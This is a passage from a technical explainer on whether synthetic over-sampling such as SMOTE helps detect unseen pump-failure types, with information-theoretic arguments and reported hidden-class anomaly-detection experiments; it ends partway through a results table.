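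A fairer test compares synthetic failures with real failures that the generator has not used, by the share of each whose nearest neighbour is a normal record. If the share is 60% for synthetic failures and 55% for real ones, interpolation has added little to the overlap. This comparison is impossible for types D and E because each has only one record, and withholding it leaves nothing to generate from.

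### When features outnumber failures

With thousands of features, a failure's nearest neighbour is hardly more similar to it than a failure picked at random. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, work out the consequences by treating seed and partner as independent draws with the same mean and variance. A weighted average of the two has the same mean, but its variance is smaller by the factor

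average of (1 − w)² + average of w² = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

SMOTE makes the minority class look less variable than it is. Statistical tests for differences between the classes also give p-values that are too small, because the synthetic points increase the apparent sample size but are not independent.

The effect on distances is more serious. Suppose the classes do not differ and every feature has a variance of 1. The squared difference from a new record then averages 2 per feature for a recorded failure, but only 5/3 for a synthetic one. With a few features, chance variation outweighs this gap. With hundreds, the gap adds up until nearly every new record has a synthetic failure as its nearest neighbour.

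In a simulation with 300 features and 80 training examples, 36 of them in the minority class, practically every test example was closest to a synthetic minority example. A nearest-neighbour classifier then assigns almost everything to the minority class. Selecting a small number of features first largely fixed the problem, and SMOTE then helped nearest-neighbour classifiers. When Blagus and Lusa applied SMOTE to data with 1,000 features, the results of most other learners barely changed, and under-sampling generally worked better.

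This matters little with ten pump sensors. But an engineer who splits a vibration signal into 1,000 frequency bands would have ten times as many features as failures, and should be wary of combining SMOTE with any distance-based method.

### How well the hull describes known failures

SMOTE's synthetic examples all lie within the convex hull of the known failures, but the hull's boundary does not separate known types of failure from new ones. The hull includes the space between types A and B, where no failure has occurred. With more than a few sensors, it also excludes most new failures of the known types.

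Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, counted how many test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images in three datasets. They described each image by 512 numbers, using either a random projection or a neural network, and used a random selection of those numbers for the count.

| Numbers per image | Test images inside the hull |
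|---|---|
| 10 | 81% to 95% |
| 20 | 12% to 52% |
| 30 | 0% to 22% |

Each of these hulls was built from at least 50,000 training images. The pump data have only 60 failures of the most common type, type A, so even with ten sensors, most new type A failures would probably fall outside the hull of the recorded ones. Suppose type A readings follow a ten-dimensional bell curve. A new failure can lie inside the hull only if at least one of the 60 recorded failures is as far from the type's average as the new one, measured in the new one's direction. The probability of that is about 18%, so at least 82% of new type A failures fall outside.

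The recorded range of each sensor is a much better guide:

| Region defined by the 60 type A records | New type A failures inside it |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | at most 18% |
| Recorded ranges of all ten sensors together | at least 67% |
| Recorded range of any one sensor | about 97% |

The figures for sensor ranges hold for any continuous distribution, if conditions do not change. A new reading has a 2 in 61 chance of falling above or below all 60 earlier ones. With ten sensors, the chance of at least one such reading is at most 20 in 61. Including the other 40 failures would widen both the ranges and the hull.

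Other work supports the view that being outside the hull is normal. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that in high dimensions most of a region's volume is close to its boundary, where a new point easily falls outside the hull of the earlier ones. Even in two dimensions, if all the failures lie on a circle, each one is outside the hull of the others. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features, but that its extent is limited.

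Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of Balestriero and colleagues' result. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into its few underlying dimensions and found that most test examples lay inside the hull there. Whether a point is inside therefore depends on how the engineer represents the data. He still agrees with them that hull membership does not seem to determine whether a model generalises.

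A reading outside the recorded range is also easier to interpret than a point outside the hull, because the engineer can see which sensor is unusual and by how much. A type A failure slightly hotter than the previous 60 is probably still type A. If sensor 10 reads far from every value in the recorded failures, as it will in type F, interpolating between those failures could not have produced a similar example.

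Ranges don't reveal unusual combinations. To detect these, the engineer can use the span of the recorded failures, which is the smallest flat space that contains them all. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, the dimension of this space determined how many examples were needed for their hull to cover new ones. Adding sensors made no difference if the data stayed in a flat four-dimensional space. Data on a curved line did not have this advantage, because the smallest flat space that contains a curve can have many dimensions.

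Measurement noise usually makes 100 failures span all ten dimensions, so in practice the engineer looks for directions in which the failures hardly vary. If inflow and outflow differed by less than 1 litre per minute in every recorded failure, they will also differ by less than that in every synthetic one. SMOTE therefore cannot produce an example of a pump that loses 20 litres per minute, even if both flows are within their usual ranges.

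This check needs many more failures than sensors, so the engineer should run it on all 100 failures together. The five type C records span at most four dimensions, and the single type D record spans none. Nearly every new failure of either type would fall outside its type's span simply because the engineer has so few records of that type.

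## Why examples made from known failures carry no news of unseen types

A generator that uses only the records, however good it is, cannot produce examples of type F before that type occurs, except by luck. This is true even of generators that draw failures from a bell curve or add random noise to recorded ones, although these, unlike SMOTE, can create a failure with an unusual reading on sensor 10.

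### What counts as a new failure type

Most resampling studies test a detector on the same kinds of failure it trained on. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, call this a closed-set problem. They argue that anomaly detection is an open-set problem, because nobody can list every anomaly in advance. But some unseen types are much less surprising than others.

An unseen type may have a new cause but familiar symptoms. Suppose type A is a worn seal, which lowers the pressure. A seal from a faulty batch of rubber may split after a week and lower the pressure in the same way. A detector that finds type A will correctly raise an alarm for this failure too, though the crew may expect the wrong fault.

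An unseen failure type may also combine familiar symptoms in a new way. Suppose type B is a blocked vent, which overheats the motor but leaves the pressure normal. A pump with both low pressure and a hot motor is a new type of failure if no recorded failure had both. Each reading is within its recorded range, and a mild case of both lies about halfway between types A and B. A full-strength case can lie outside the convex hull of the recorded failures, but a logistic regression would probably flag it anyway, because it adds the effects of the two symptoms.

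Finally, an unseen type may have symptoms that no recorded failure had. Type F, for example, involves sensor 10, which did not matter in any of the type A to E failures used to train the detector.

### What it would mean to reveal a type

People who hope that synthetic failures will "reveal" a new type may mean that the examples represent it (some have the readings that it will have), help to detect it (a detector trained with them flags more of its failures), or show that it exists (they give the engineer a reason to believe that it does).

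A dataset can contain an example of a failure type, a detector can catch it, and an engineer can know it exists, each without the others. An engineer who draws random values for all ten sensors will eventually produce a record that looks like type F, along with records of countless failures that will never happen. Nothing marks the right record, so the engineer doesn't learn that type F exists. A detector that flags every pump will catch type F without any example of it. An engineer can also learn from a manufacturer's warning letter that type F exists, even if the letter contains no sensor readings.

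### The argument

The argument has two premises:

1. The generator uses only the recorded data and random numbers.
2. The records were equally likely whichever of the possible unseen types is the real one.

It follows that the synthetic failures were equally likely too, so they give no reason to prefer one possible type to another.

To see why, write U for the real unseen type, D for the records and S for the synthetic failures. The probability of getting a particular set of synthetic failures is

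P(S | U) = sum over all possible D of P(S | D) × P(D | U)

The first factor does not contain U (premise 1), and the second is the same for every U (premise 2), so the whole sum is the same for every U. An engineer who thought type F was as likely to raise the reading of sensor 10 as to lower it should still think so after generating a million synthetic failures.

The data-processing inequality extends this to cases in which the records do contain some information about unseen types. It uses mutual information, I(U; D), which is the average amount by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about U. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when D and U are independent. Under premise 1,

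I(U; S) ≤ I(U; D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and S jointly contain about U can be split in two ways:

I(U; D, S) = I(U; D) + I(U; S | D)

I(U; D, S) = I(U; S) + I(U; D | S)

The term I(U; S | D) is the information about the unseen type that the synthetic failures add to the records. Premise 1 makes it zero, so setting the two lines equal gives I(U; S) = I(U; D) − I(U; D | S). Because I(U; D | S) cannot be negative, the synthetic failures contain no more information about the unseen type than the records do. Under premise 2, the records contain none, so the synthetic failures contain none either.

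Random numbers do not change this, because they are independent of U. They make the synthetic failures more varied, but no more likely to vary toward the unseen types. The proof covers any generator that meets premise 1, whether it is SMOTE, a neural network or a method not yet invented. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) train generators on simulations of molecules and compare generating synthetic data to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no detail.

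In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove a matching result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number, such as the average pressure in failing pumps. The records and any quantity of synthetic samples together contain exactly as much Fisher information as the records alone. Likewise, drawing more resamples adds no Fisher information in the bootstrap, a standard method that estimates uncertainty by resampling a data set many times.

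Dale and colleagues limit their claim to statistical inference and say predictive models need separate treatment, but the mutual information argument also applies to a detector. Training computes the detector from the records, the synthetic failures and additional random numbers, so the detector cannot contain more information about type F than the records do.

### Two fleets with identical records

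Suppose two fleets of pumps, one in the north and one in the south, have identical sets of 100,000 records, and neither has had a type F failure yet. When one occurs, it will raise the reading on sensor 10 in the north but lower it in the south.

If the engineers in both places run the same generator with the same random numbers, they get identical synthetic failures. With different random numbers their results will differ, but every possible result is as likely in the north as in the south. Someone given only the synthetic failures would therefore guess the right fleet half the time.

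The two fleets therefore also get the same detector, apart from differences due to chance. What happens when type F arrives depends on how that detector treats sensor 10:

| Effect of sensor 10 on the detector | Type F in the north | Type F in the south |
|---|---|---|
| High readings raise an alarm | Found | Missed |
| Low readings raise an alarm | Missed | Found |
| No effect | Missed | Missed |
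| Both high and low readings raise an alarm | Found | Found |

A detector that flags both high and low readings works in both fleets, although it contains no information about which fleet it is in. It relies on the assumption that a failing pump will have unusual readings. This assumption is often sensible, and novelty detectors depend on it, but it did not come from the recorded failures.

The assumption can also be false. Suppose a novelty detector scores each pump by how far sensor 10's reading is from its average, and normal readings are spread evenly above and below that average. If a failure type leaves the distances the same as usual but puts every reading above the average, the detector will flag failing pumps exactly as often as normal ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that,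 under a mild condition, every test that reduces a record to a single score will flag some kinds of abnormal record no more often than normal ones, even with perfect knowledge of normal data. A different score would catch this failure type but miss another.

Assuming more about how unseen cases differ from normal ones helps only if the assumption is fairly specific. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study detectors that train only on normal data. They prove that assuming unseen cases never have the same readings as normal ones is not enough, because any finite set of records fits infinitely many borders between the two. If a minimum distance between normal and unseen readings is also known, a detector can learn to separate them given enough normal data. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution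 Detection*, prove several further impossibility theorems, but point out that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Given these theorems, it is still worth trying to detect unseen failures, as long as one states the assumptions made about them.

### What happens to sensor 10 during training

In the recorded failures, sensor 10 behaves as it does in normal operation. Training fits the classifier to differences between the two classes, so these examples give it no basis for putting weight on this sensor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about image classifiers. A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart need not learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and in the paper's example the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats.

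A trained neural network may suppress some of the features that would distinguish unknown classes from known ones. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that the network's small weights suppress features that do not help to separate the known classes. Their method therefore uses the features both before and after the network applies these weights.

If sensor 10's readings follow the same bell curve in both classes and are unrelated to the other sensors, a logistic regression trained on only 100 failures will typically give the sensor a weight of about 0.1 per standard deviation rather than exactly zero. The weight will be positive or negative by chance. If it is positive and type F moves sensor 10 by six standard deviations, the predicted odds of failure are multiplied by about 1.8 in the north and 0.55 in the south. Neither change is large enough to matter when the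 other nine sensors look normal.

Balancing the data by duplication makes this chance result look statistically significant. A weight of 0.1 that was about one standard error from zero now appears to be over 20 standard errors away, because the usual standard-error formula treats each copy as an independent observation.

Over-sampling can do more harm to a decision tree. If sensor 10 is irrelevant to failure, its most extreme reading among 100 failures is typically about 2.7 standard deviations from the average. About 690 of the 99,900 normal records lie further out than that. In the original data, the expected number of failures that far out is only 0.7, so finding none means nothing. Balancing raises the expected number to about 690, but there are still none, so the tree can wrongly learn that extreme readings indicate normal operation.

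An extreme reading on sensor 10 now looks like strong evidence that the pump is healthy. A deep tree can easily create a leaf for such readings and score it zero. When type F occurs in either fleet, its records fall into that leaf. This can happen with duplication, class weighting or SMOTE, since none of them adds failures beyond the recorded range.

SMOTE also narrows the spread of sensor 10 within the recorded range. Blagus and Lusa's earlier calculation gave synthetic examples two-thirds of the original variance, but it assumed that seed and partner are independent. They found that this assumption holds for data with very many features, but that the two are positively correlated in data with few. If the correlation on sensor 10 is r, and seed and partner have the same variance, the synthetic examples keep 2/3 + r/3 of that variance. With ten sensors, the narrowing is therefore probably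 milder, but it still makes unusual readings look more typical of normal pumps than they are.

### Generators that go beyond the recorded failures

Even a generator that can leave the convex hull is unlikely to produce a failure type far from the recorded ones. Suppose it draws sensor 10 from a bell curve fitted to the recorded failures, and type F lies six standard deviations above the average. The chance that even one of 99,800 synthetic failures has a sensor 10 reading that high is about 1 in 10,000.

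If the engineer makes the bell curve three times as wide, about 2,270 synthetic failures will have a sensor 10 reading at least as high as type F's in the north, and about as many will have one at least as low as type F's in the south. But the factor of three is the engineer's assumption about how far future failures may differ from known ones, and nothing in the records supports three over two or ten.

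These examples may not help much either. Their other nine readings still resemble known failures, whereas a type F pump looks normal on all nine. A logistic regression will also gain almost nothing from them, because the high and low readings cancel out and leave the weight on sensor 10 near zero. A decision tree could use them, because it can treat the two extremes separately.

Targeting a single direction is no better. If the next type will move one of the ten sensors either up or down, there are 20 possibilities, and a generator that picks one without outside information has a 5% chance of being right. A generator that covers all 20 is producing artificial anomalies on the assumption that failures move one sensor at a time, not predicting type F.

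Li, Lu and colleagues show that recognising unseen types depends heavily on choosing suitable examples. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

### Unseen types that share symptoms with known ones

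The second premise is often false. Pumps obey the same physics whatever breaks, so different faults may well share some symptoms. Suppose all five seen types increased the pump's power consumption. If an engineer treats failure types as random draws from a common pool, and starts with no view about how many of them increase consumption, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 86%, that the next type also increases it.

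In this case the records do contain information about an unseen type. A generator can pass on some of it but, by the data-processing inequality, cannot add to it. The evidence still covers only five types, whether the training set has 100 failures or 99,900. An engineer who counted synthetic failures as separate evidence would be far too confident about a sixth type.

Training on known failures can also make a detector worse at finding new types. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) found in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* that when the labelled anomalies in the training data differ from those the detector later encounters, the labels can help or harm detection, depending on the case. Ding and colleagues give the example of leather inspection, where a colour stain looks very different from a fold or a cut. A detector trained on one kind of defect can become so specialised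 that it misses the others.

The records may also be evidence that unseen types exist, though they don't show what those types look like. Types D and E have occurred only once each, so it is plausible that other rare types have not occurred yet. Balancing by duplication hides this evidence, because types D and E then have 999 records each. An engineer who wants to estimate how much remains unseen should count the original failures.

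### Knowledge from outside the records

A generator with outside knowledge does not meet the first premise. Call the knowledge K. Li, Sun and Deng show that the limit then becomes

I(U; D, K) = I(U; D) + I(U; K | D)

The last term is what outside knowledge adds to the records. This knowledge may come from a physical model, a specification or a person who rejects implausible examples. For example, if a wiring diagram showed that the fault behind type F in the southern fleet cuts the supply to sensor 10, an engineer could write a generator that produces failures with low readings on that sensor. The synthetic failures would distinguish the two fleets because the diagram distinguishes them.

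Some common forms of data augmentation add knowledge that the programmer had before seeing any of the data. As Dale and colleagues note, rotating the images in a training set teaches an object detector that orientation does not matter. Adding the rotated copies is often easier than building that knowledge into the model.

Synthetic failures from another organisation can also contain new information if that organisation trained its generator on other pumps. A manufacturer with records from 1,000 fleets may already have seen type F. Dale and colleagues warn that the two sets of records may overlap. If the manufacturer's data include the engineer's own pumps, some of the apparently new evidence repeats what the engineer already has. The engineer also needs to know how many real failures the generator was trained on, because a million synthetic failures may be based on only three real ones.

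Filtering can help identify unseen failure types only if the filter uses outside information. A classifier trained on the same records can remove poor synthetic failures, as in the study of four GANs described earlier, but it cannot distinguish real unseen types from invented ones. A mechanic who knows how the pumps break might be able to. But incorrect outside information, such as a mechanic's mistaken belief or a wiring diagram for the wrong model, would lead the generator to produce the wrong failures.

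### Alarms without information about the type

Classifiers do sometimes flag classes they have never seen. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that image classifiers do this mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. In one of their networks, an image from a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, and an image from a new class about six. A low total is then a warning, even though the network has no feature for whatever is new in the image.

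They compare this with an experiment from 1970, in which researchers raised kittens in surroundings with only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. When a researcher shook a rod, a cat raised with vertical stripes would play with it if the rod was vertical but ignore it if the rod was horizontal.

Detecting what is missing can work for pumps too. If a healthy pump has a regular pressure pulse and an unseen fault stops that pulse, a detector that relies on it may raise an alarm. It would do so in both fleets, without needing any information about the fault.

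Such a detector has little evidence of type F, because the other nine sensors still show all the familiar signs of normal operation. Dietterich and Guyer describe a similar weakness in images that contain both a familiar object and a new one. The familiar object activates its usual features, and the new one goes unnoticed. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose features are new.

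A detector can also make the opposite error and mistake something known for something new. Dietterich and Guyer found that blurring a known object made it much harder to distinguish from a new one. A pump with a loose cable could set off a false alarm in the same way, because some of its usual readings would be missing.

### Why synthetic data can still help with known types

Synthetic failures never add information, but they can still improve a detector, as the Gaussian generator MGS did on the Phoneme data. The inequality limits how much information the data contain, but it does not guarantee that a learner will use all of it. A decision tree trained on 39 examples may draw a ragged boundary, which synthetic examples can smooth.

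Huang and colleagues measured a gain of this kind. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular movement and used it to generate more. Estimates from the synthetic data were about as accurate as estimates from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation. The error fell at first as they generated more data, then levelled off.

The error can be split into three parts. The first is the noise from drawing a limited number of synthetic samples, which disappears as the number grows. The second comes from the particular training data and training run, and the third is the generator's systematic bias. Drawing more synthetic samples reduces neither the second nor the third. The generator can still give better results than the original data if its smoothing removes more error from noise than its bias adds.

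Smoothing may also help with an unseen type that lies close to known ones, such as a mild mixture of types A and B. This assumes that failures with similar readings belong together, which is often true. SMOTE also assumes this when it interpolates. But smoothing does not help with type F, which resembles normal operation far more than it resembles any known failure.

### The conclusion that survives

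Synthetic failures made only from the records and random numbers contain no more information about unseen types than the records do, however many the engineer generates. When the records contain nothing about a type, as with F, the synthetic failures cannot show that it exists. They can represent it or help to detect it only by chance, or because an assumption built into the generator or the detector happens to be correct.

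Before using a generator to prepare for unseen failures, an engineer can ask whether its output would change if type F lowered the reading of sensor 10 instead of raising it. If not, the synthetic failures cannot help determine which way type F moves the reading. If the output would change, the generator must be using information from outside the records, such as a physical model or data from another fleet, and the engineer should check how reliable that source is.

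## How detectors trained on known failures perform on unseen types

Training on known failures helps a detector find an unseen type only if the known and unseen types have something in common, and researchers can't work out from theory how often they do. Instead, they leave some known types out of the training data and check whether the detector still finds them. The results vary widely. In one experiment, the same training examples raised recall on one omitted type from 2% to 93% and lowered it on another from 99% to 38%.

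### How to run a hidden-type test

For the pumps, a hidden-type test has five steps:

1. Remove all type A failures from the training data and from the data for choosing settings.
2. Train one detector on normal records and the other 40 failures.
3. Train a second detector on normal records alone.
4. Set the two thresholds so that both detectors flag the same share of new normal records, say 1%.
5. Compare the two detectors' recall on type A.

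The engineer then repeats the test with a different type hidden. The result is hard to interpret without the second detector, because a recall of 60% on a hidden type is not good if a detector trained without any failures finds 80%. The two detectors must be compared at the same false positive rate, since any detector can raise its recall by flagging more cases. Many studies instead report ROC-AUC, which needs no threshold but also counts performance at false positive rates too high for any maintenance crew to accept.

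The pump data are enough to test only two of the five types properly. The last column below shows the lower end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for a detector that finds every hidden failure.

| Hidden type | Failures left for training | Failures for testing | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 94% |
| B | 67 | 33 | 90% |
| C | 95 | 5 | 57% |
| D or E | 99 | 1 | 21% |

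Hiding type A also removes more than half of the known failures, so a poor result may partly reflect a shortage of examples.

Somebody has already noticed and recorded each hidden type. A type that has never occurred, such as F, may be stranger or harder to notice, so these tests may overestimate how well a detector would catch it.

### Large gains on similar types, large losses on others

Ye and colleagues ran this comparison with six detectors on three data sets. For each data set, they picked one class as normal and one as the known anomaly, then measured recall on every other class separately. They set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%.

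Their main comparison is between two closely related detectors, Deep SVDD and Deep SAD. Deep SVDD trains a neural network on normal data only, to move normal records close to a fixed point, and scores each record by its distance from that point. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep SAD, which also uses known anomalies. Each normal record adds its squared distance from the point to the training loss, and each known anomaly adds 1 divided by its squared distance, so minimising the loss pushes known anomalies away from the point.

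One data set contains measurements of mobile-phone radio spectrum, with four kinds of attack. The researchers trained on 20,000 normal measurements and gave Deep SAD another 2,000 from one kind of attack.

| Attack | Recall, normal data only | Recall, trained with 10 ms narrowband attacks | Recall, trained with unblocked wideband attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
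| Wideband, blocked | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unblocked | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training with one narrowband attack made the detector very good at finding both narrowband attacks, but it then missed at least half of the wideband attacks, nearly all of which it had found before. Testing only on narrowband attacks would have shown the improvement but not the loss.

The detector trained only on normal data found just 2% to 3% of the narrowband attacks, which is worse than flagging 5% of all measurements at random. Adding examples of a wideband attack to the training data barely changed this rate, which had little room to fall.

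Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale clothing images, shows the same pattern in more detail. Tops were the normal class, and the known anomalies were shirts, sneakers or an equal mixture of the two.

| Item | Normal data only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
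| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

With shirts as the known anomaly, average recall on the eight hidden classes went only from 38% to 40%, but recall rose by 78 percentage points for coats and fell by 63 for boots. The same happened with a different pair of detectors based on autoencoders, networks that compress a record and then try to reconstruct it. Their average recall on the hidden classes went from 54% to 55%, while recall on trousers fell from 59% to 7%. Anyone who runs a hidden-type test should therefore report each type separately.

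Ye and colleagues conclude that the losses are worst when the known anomalies resemble normal data. If tops are normal and shirts are the known anomalies, the two look so similar that the network has to change a lot to separate them, and those changes can bring boots and trousers closer to the normal data. The threshold may also contribute. If some tops look enough like shirts to get high scores, the engineer has to raise the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 5%, and a boot whose score has not changed can then fall below it.

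Sneakers look very different from tops, and training with them barely reduced Deep SAD's performance. But training another detector, the hypersphere classifier, with sneakers reduced its recall on trousers from 32% to 11%.

Training on known anomalies that resemble normal data does not always reduce recall on unseen types. In a test on satellite images, very damp grey soil was the normal class and damp grey soil was the known anomaly. Recall rose on two unseen classes, including from 67% to 92% on red soil, and fell on the other two, including from 40% to 19% on soil with vegetation stubble.

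For the pumps, the riskiest failures to train on would be mild ones that look almost normal. The recall figures would also be lower in practice, because a crew would need a much stricter threshold. A 5% false positive rate means 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 normal pump records.

### Training on a single class of defect

Many of these tests use ordinary objects relabelled as anomalies. Ding and colleagues argue that this makes the task unrealistic, because real defects often differ only slightly from normal products. They instead used photographs of real anomalies, such as damaged carpet and fabric, faulty solar cells, unusual rocks on Mars and lesions in the digestive tract.

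In the hard setting, the detector trains on normal images and either one or ten examples from a single anomaly class. The test set leaves out that class, so every test anomaly belongs to a class the detector has not seen. The experiment is repeated with each anomaly class as the known one. The baseline is KDAD, a detector trained on normal images only.

The table gives the average ROC-AUC for two of the supervised detectors. FLOS is an ordinary classifier trained with focal loss, a loss for imbalanced data that gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly. DevNet pushes the scores of known anomalies far from those of normal images.

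| Data set | Normal only | FLOS, 1 example | DevNet, 1 example | FLOS, 10 examples | DevNet, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.847 |
| Metal_nut | 0.734 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.922 | 0.965 |
| AITEX (fabric) | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| ELPV (solar cells) | 0.737 | 0.691 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.702 |
| Mastcam (Mars) | 0.644 | 0.524 | 0.511 | 0.616 | 0.588 |
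| Hyper-Kvasir (digestive tract) | 0.403 | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.786 | 0.822 |

On Mastcam, both supervised detectors were hardly better than random when trained on one known example, and even with ten they stayed below the normal-only baseline. On Metal_nut, a single example of one defect was enough to beat the baseline by 0.12.

Ding and colleagues write that existing supervised detectors did worse than the baseline on most of the data sets. But in their averages for training with one example, FLOS and DevNet each did worse than the baseline on three data sets and better on three. Beating the baseline on Hyper-Kvasir is weak evidence, because the baseline's ROC-AUC there is below 0.5, so it tended to rank lesions as more normal than healthy tissue. The baseline, KDAD, also uses a different network from the other detectors, so the known anomalies may not account for the whole difference. The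 comparison between Deep SVDD and Deep SAD is less affected by this problem.

A detector's performance on unseen defects depends heavily on which defect it was trained with. On Carpet, DevNet trained with one example of a thread defect had a ROC-AUC of 0.912 on the other defects, compared with 0.750 for the baseline. When the one example was a cut, its ROC-AUC was 0.666, compared with 0.766 for the baseline.

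Training on one type of anomaly can also help a detector find another without the reverse being true. ELPV has two anomaly classes, "mono" and "poly". With ten poly examples, DevNet scored 0.804 on the hidden mono class, compared with the baseline's 0.679. With ten mono examples, it scored 0.599 on poly, compared with the baseline's 0.796. So if training on type A helps a pump detector find type B, the engineer can't assume that training on type B would help it find type A.

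In a second setting, the ten examples came at random from all the anomaly classes. DevNet's score rose from 0.588 to 0.790 on Mastcam, which has 11 classes, and from 0.683 to 0.887 on AITEX. Part of this improvement comes from an easier test set, which now includes classes the detector has seen. Most studies of resampling test detectors in roughly this way, so their scores could greatly overstate how well a detector would catch a new type of pump failure.

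### What artificial anomalies added

Ding and colleagues also built their own detector, DRA, and measured what each part contributed. The simplest version learns only from known defects. The next version adds artificial anomalies. For industrial images, these are normal pictures with a patch moved and recoloured, and for medical images, they are pictures from another medical data set. The complete detector also compares each image with a few normal reference images and has a separate part that scores how normal the whole image looks.

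These are the average ROC-AUCs on hidden classes, with ten known examples:

| Data set | Known defects only | With artificial anomalies | Complete detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.935 |
| AITEX | 0.687 | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| ELPV | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.766 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.844 |

Artificial anomalies improved performance on three data sets, though the gain on AITEX is smaller than the variation between runs. They clearly reduced performance on Hyper-Kvasir, and the researchers suggest that the artificial anomalies were too unlike real lesions. On Carpet, the other two parts of the complete detector together improved performance about three times as much as the artificial anomalies did.

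The source of the artificial anomalies also had a large effect. On Carpet, the complete detector scored 0.935 with moved patches and 0.779 with images from a glaucoma data set. On Hyper-Kvasir, the glaucoma images worked better, scoring 0.844 against 0.751 for moved patches. An engineer can't work out from ten examples of one defect which source will suit the others, so choosing one requires some knowledge of the product.

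### Does over-sampling help with hidden types?

Few studies measure how over-sampling affects the detection of unseen types. *AnoOnly* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes a direct comparison using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The labelled anomalies came from one, three or five of those nine classes and were over-sampled by repeating them, like the duplicated pump failures.

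They tested Deep SAD and a modified version, AnoOnly, which removes the penalty for giving normal records high scores. Normal data still influence AnoOnly through batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values by their average and spread in each small batch of records. Nearly every record in a batch is normal, so the rescaling mostly reflects normal data. The table gives ROC-AUC on the hidden classes.

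| Known classes | Deep SAD | Deep SAD, over-sampled | AnoOnly | AnoOnly, over-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.751 | 0.789 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.776 | 0.799 | 0.784 |

Over-sampling improved Deep SAD's detection of hidden classes in every case, by up to 0.14. It had no effect on AnoOnly's detection with one known class and made it slightly worse with three or five. The researchers had expected repetition to make a detector overfit the known classes, but they conclude that the bigger problem for Deep SAD was that anomalies had too little influence on training.

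This is consistent with the argument that copies contain no new information. The labelled photographs already contained useful information about the hidden classes, perhaps because some classes share shapes or backgrounds, but Deep SAD had not used it. AnoOnly gained at least as much from the same photographs in nearly every case, without repeating any.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Only 10% of the anomalies in the training data had labels, and the detectors treated the rest as normal. If those unlabeled anomalies included hidden classes, Deep SAD was being trained to accept the same classes it would later be tested on, and over-sampling may have helped by reducing the influence of those examples. The detectors also used features from a network pretrained on other images, from which it may have learned something about the hidden classes.

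It is also unclear how much changing the weights helps in other set-ups. In tests on all their data sets together, Zhou and colleagues improved Deep SAD by reducing the weight on normal data to as little as a millionth. Ruff and colleagues, who trained the whole network themselves, varied the weight on labelled examples from 0.01 to 100 and found fairly little difference. None of these experiments used SMOTE, so they do not show whether interpolated examples would help or hurt the detection of hidden types.

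### More known types, or more examples of one type

If training on one known type can mislead a detector, training on more types should help, and the results on clothing images support this. When Ye and colleagues replaced half the shirts with sneakers, recall rose from 29% to 95% on boots and from 26% to 92% on sandals, although both classes were still withheld from training. Only trousers stayed well below the result from training on normal examples alone.

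Ruff and colleagues tested variety more systematically on three sets of images, each with ten classes. In their first experiment, one class was normal, one supplied the labelled anomalies and the other eight were hidden. They repeated this for every pair of normal and known classes. With 5% of the training data labelled, the average ROC-AUCs were:

| Data set | Deep SVDD, normal data only | Ordinary classifier | Deep SAD |
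|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.967 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.905 |
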